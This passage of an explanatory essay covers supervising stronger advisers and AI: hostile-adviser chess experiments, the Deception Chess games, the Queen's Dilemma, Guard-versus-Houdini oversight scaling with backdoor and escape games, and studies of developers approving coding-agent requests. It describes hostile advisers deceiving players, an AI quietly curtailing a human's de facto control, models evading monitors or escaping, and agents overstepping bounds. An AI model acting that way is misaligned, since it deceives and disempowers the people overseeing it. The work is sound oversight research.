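Miller and colleagues proposed building machines of this second kind on purpose. Before a game, a player is randomly assigned either a friendly adviser, which suggests moves to help the player win, or a hostile one, which suggests moves to make the player lose. Both are far better at chess than the player and the opponent. The player knows the probability of getting each type, but not which one they have. The researchers would set that probability so that always ignoring the adviser beats always obeying it, then see whether the player can do better than either.

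Suppose a player would score 0.50 alone, 0.95 by obeying a friendly adviser and 0.05 by obeying a hostile one. Blind obedience then improves the player's expected score only if the adviser is more than 50 per cent likely to be friendly. In a nearly lost position, where the player might score 0.02 alone, 0.40 with a friendly adviser and 0 with a hostile one, the threshold falls to 5 per cent because the player has little left to lose.

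Miller and colleagues also describe a game where a prize lies behind one of N doors and only the adviser knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/N. A player who obeys wins whenever the adviser is friendly, so obeying is better than guessing if the adviser is friendly with probability greater than 1/N. With ten doors, an adviser who is hostile four times out of five is still worth obeying. Such cases provide little evidence about judging advice, because the player follows it without evaluating it. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's own estimate of the chance of winning, to identify positions where the player has become desperate.

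They most want to know when a well-trained player stops listening altogether. If the player ignored every adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, that would be a worse sign for dealing with a powerful AI than if the cutoff were 20 per cent. To check whether the player is listening, they propose a format close to the Other Game. The player picks a move before seeing the advice, and afterwards may play only that move or one of the adviser's.

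A hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly a few turns later, because the player would notice obvious blunders and stop listening. This requires knowledge of how people see chess as well as of chess itself. The adviser must also give good advice to earn trust, which improves the position of the player it is trying to defeat.

A hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can, which makes the friendly adviser's job harder too. If the friendly adviser's best move looks strange, the player may think it is a trap. The adviser may do better to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand, but then the player's ability limits the quality of the advice, as Hugh's does in Christiano's scheme.

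The training would need four programs: a player, two advisers and an opponent. They would learn by playing against each other, as AlphaZero did, but the opponent would train separately, with no information that the advisers exist. People would replace the player program only after this training. The paper describes the design but reports no games.

### Deception Chess

Volunteers on the forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets help from three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The advisers argue in a shared chat, and the player makes the final decision.

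The advisers could not use engines, because they were supposed to explain their own reasoning or lie about it. Zane also ruled out letting them play a disputed line to the end, the method Alice used to catch her faulty program in Lipton and Regan's puzzles. Nobody can test an AI's plan for the real world this way and then take it back.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800–900 | New to chess |
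| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
| Time limit | 3 hours in total | 3 hours in total |
| Time used | About 2½ hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |

The ratings for the first game are Zane's rough estimates on the US federation's scale. Those for the second are from Chess.com, and he thinks its ratings for its own programs are inflated.

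By these estimates, the first player, Alex, was about 400 points weaker than Komodo and would have scored about 9 per cent without help. Alex won, even though at the end Alex thought it 70 per cent likely that aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. On move 21, Zane, the actual honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer called it a plot to get the queen trapped and argued for a quieter move, which Alex believed and which was in fact better. On move 30, Zane proposed a pawn sacrifice that would have simplified to a won endgame, but everyone found it too suspicious to play.

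The liars gave mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust, and by the time they wanted to use it, Komodo was making mistakes of its own. One of the liars, Adam, recommended a pointless king move several times. He felt he could not back down, since an honest adviser would not have changed his mind because two known liars disagreed with him.

Max, the player, lost the second game mainly because of one move. His knight could capture a rook, but his queen was under attack. One of the liars, Blake, told him to take the rook. The honest adviser, Conor, called this a horrible blunder. Max feared running out of time and took the rook at once. White captured the queen and checkmated him twelve moves later. Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying, but he had not realised there were two liars.

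Max was also unsure how to read chess notation. On move 15 the advisers suggested one pawn move and he played another by mistake. Zane considered the confusion and the lack of time flaws that made the game harder to interpret. A commenter replied that they were part of what the experiment should measure, because people who take advice from a far more capable machine will also be confused and short of time, and the advisers' job includes anticipating the resulting errors.

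Another commenter objected that a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers, and that nobody will ask their grandmother to make an AI safe. The first commenter replied that even today's experts may understand AI safety about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Zane thinks the people in the real case will be clear about their goal but confused about which actions achieve it.

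A game with the same player and three honest advisers would have settled much of this dispute. A loss would have shown that Max could be beaten without being lied to, while a win would have suggested that the confusion mattered mainly because the liars could exploit it. The second game shows that a beginner with contradictory advice and little time can lose, which is not surprising. The liars did better as the skill gap grew, which worried Zane, but the player, the opponent and the advisers had all changed between the two games.

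Neither game used a machine as an adviser. Club players rated 1500 to 1900 are much worse than an engine at finding a bad move that looks good, and they are also worse at giving honest advice, as Zane's queen move shows. A follow-up, *AI debate*, invited weaker players to judge written arguments between two "AIs", but a person wrote those arguments too. In one position, a reader who questioned both sides chose h4, which left White about two pawns behind, while the honest side's pawn move would have kept White about two pawns ahead.

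### When the machine plans around its supervisor

A machine can reduce a person's control without being hostile. *The Queen's Dilemma* makes this argument with the game described earlier, in which a human and an AI share the black pieces and the human gets a turn only after rolling a six. On that turn the human may move the queen or pass, while the AI may move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed, since an AI acts many times for each human decision.

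The AI can end up restricting the queen just by calculating which move has the higher expected score. Suppose one move leaves the queen free and has an expected score of 0.60 if the AI also plays the next turn, but only 0.30 if the human does, because the human often blunders in such positions. Another move restricts the queen and has expected scores of 0.57 and 0.54. If the human has a one in six chance of playing next, the first move averages 0.55 and the second 0.565, so an AI that puts winning first will restrict the queen. The worse the human plays, the more often restricting the queen will have the higher expected score.

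In the post's terms, the human keeps de jure (formal) control but loses most of the de facto (practical) control. Experiments by Hamade and colleagues support part of this argument. Their engine Expector made the same kind of calculation about its weak partner and won more games than an engine that ignored the partner's weaknesses. But Expector helped its partner choose well, and the experiments did not test whether it left the partner fewer real options.

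In the Other Game, a proposer trained on the team's results might learn something similar. If the chooser often picks badly, the best lists would consist of near-duplicates, because a bad choice would then do little harm. The person would still choose among three moves every turn, but would lose control of the game as the team became stronger.

A reader of the post objected that the dilemma comes from leaving something out of the goal. The human evidently wants to take part as well as win, so an AI that shared all of the human's goals would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to let the human take part. If the AI does not share them, the human can bargain by threatening to play badly whenever the queen does get a turn. Shutting the queen in completely would also put their side at a disadvantage, because the opponent's queen stays free.

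The post's author replied that he was not sure human agency can be written into a goal. If it can, the machine would give the human exactly as much freedom to spoil the game as the human prefers, and he saw no fundamental problem with that. He was more interested in how a machine's knowledge of human weakness might affect everything it does. The reader's objection is a good answer to the game as the post describes it, because the human there tells the AI to put winning above all else. It is less reassuring in practice, because people often give a machine a simple target and notice only later what they left out.

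The same reader would have removed the die and given the human every sixth turn, to keep chance out of the game. The author said he meant it as a metaphor, and that chess might not be the right model for a mathematical study.

### Measuring supervision on the Elo scale

None of these games measures how much stronger a machine can be before supervision fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this using language models as both the supervisor, or "Guard", and the supervised "Houdini", which tries to get away with something. They had many models play each other and used the same formula as in chess to give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

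They assume that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play it, then rises in a straight line with general Elo, and flattens again once play is perfect. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, so a program that has found this rule wouldn't play better if it were more intelligent.

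The four main games had no perfect strategy within reach.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Of the four games, Debate is the most like a selection format, because the judge picks between two opposing proposals. It has the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so at a gap of 400 points the debate gives the judge almost no help. In the other three games, a Guard acting at random would almost never win, so even a 10 per cent success rate is an achievement.

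These rates already include help from models in between. In what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose catching deception is so much easier than deceiving that a Guard is an even match for a Houdini 400 points above it in general Elo. Direct oversight then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With one model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. A second intermediate model lowers this to 56 per cent. If a Guard is an even match only for a Houdini with the same general Elo, adding one intermediate model lowers the success rate from 9 per cent to 6 per cent.

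The success rates fall further as the gap grows beyond 400 points. They cannot be applied to a person choosing an engine's moves, because no people took part as overseers, general Elo is a different scale from a chess rating, and the models were prompted to play villains. An ordinary chess engine isn't designed to deceive the chooser. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps as independent, although a mistake in one could affect the next.

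### How often people approve what an AI proposes

Programmers already supervise machines one step at a time. Many coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests.

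That figure alone does not show that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and compare two hypothetical reviewers.

| Per 10,000 requests | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 100 | 14 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 200 | 286 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0 | 86 |

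Two supervisors can have the same approval rate even if one catches every bad proposal and the other catches almost none. Likewise, a chess player who follows the engine on 97 per cent of turns could be paying little attention or could be an excellent judge of when to override it. Somebody has to know which proposals were bad to tell the difference.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so differences between people who had short and long sessions could explain part of this decline. The testers also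 worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The humans caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or by about half a percentage point. Here too, humans added little to a strong machine. But the test measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have caught them all. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most permission requests with this check.

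Users of Claude Code are much more likely to reject a proposal when it is a plan, and they reject 39 per cent of plans. This would fit Althöfer's division of labour, in which the person judges the plan and leaves the details to the machine. But plans might also be wrong more often than single commands, or users might reject them as an easy way to ask for changes.

Careful people can be selective about what they check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. The volunteers described their own habits, and the survey can't show whether knowing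 about incidents changes behaviour or whether heavy users hear about more of them.

Developers may also approve requests because they are tired, so Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its bounds. Rules that the participants had written beforehand blocked even fewer of these actions than checking each one did, which supports choosing step by step over giving instructions in advance.

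Users can't judge some of an AI agent's requests from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. All the reports describe failures, so they don't show how often review works. In chess, the human can at least see a move's immediate effect, and an engine can display the continuation it predicts.

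Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give their agents more freedom. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. The Other Game is bounded and can be made observable, but a chooser who learns a move's purpose one turn after playing it cannot take the move back.
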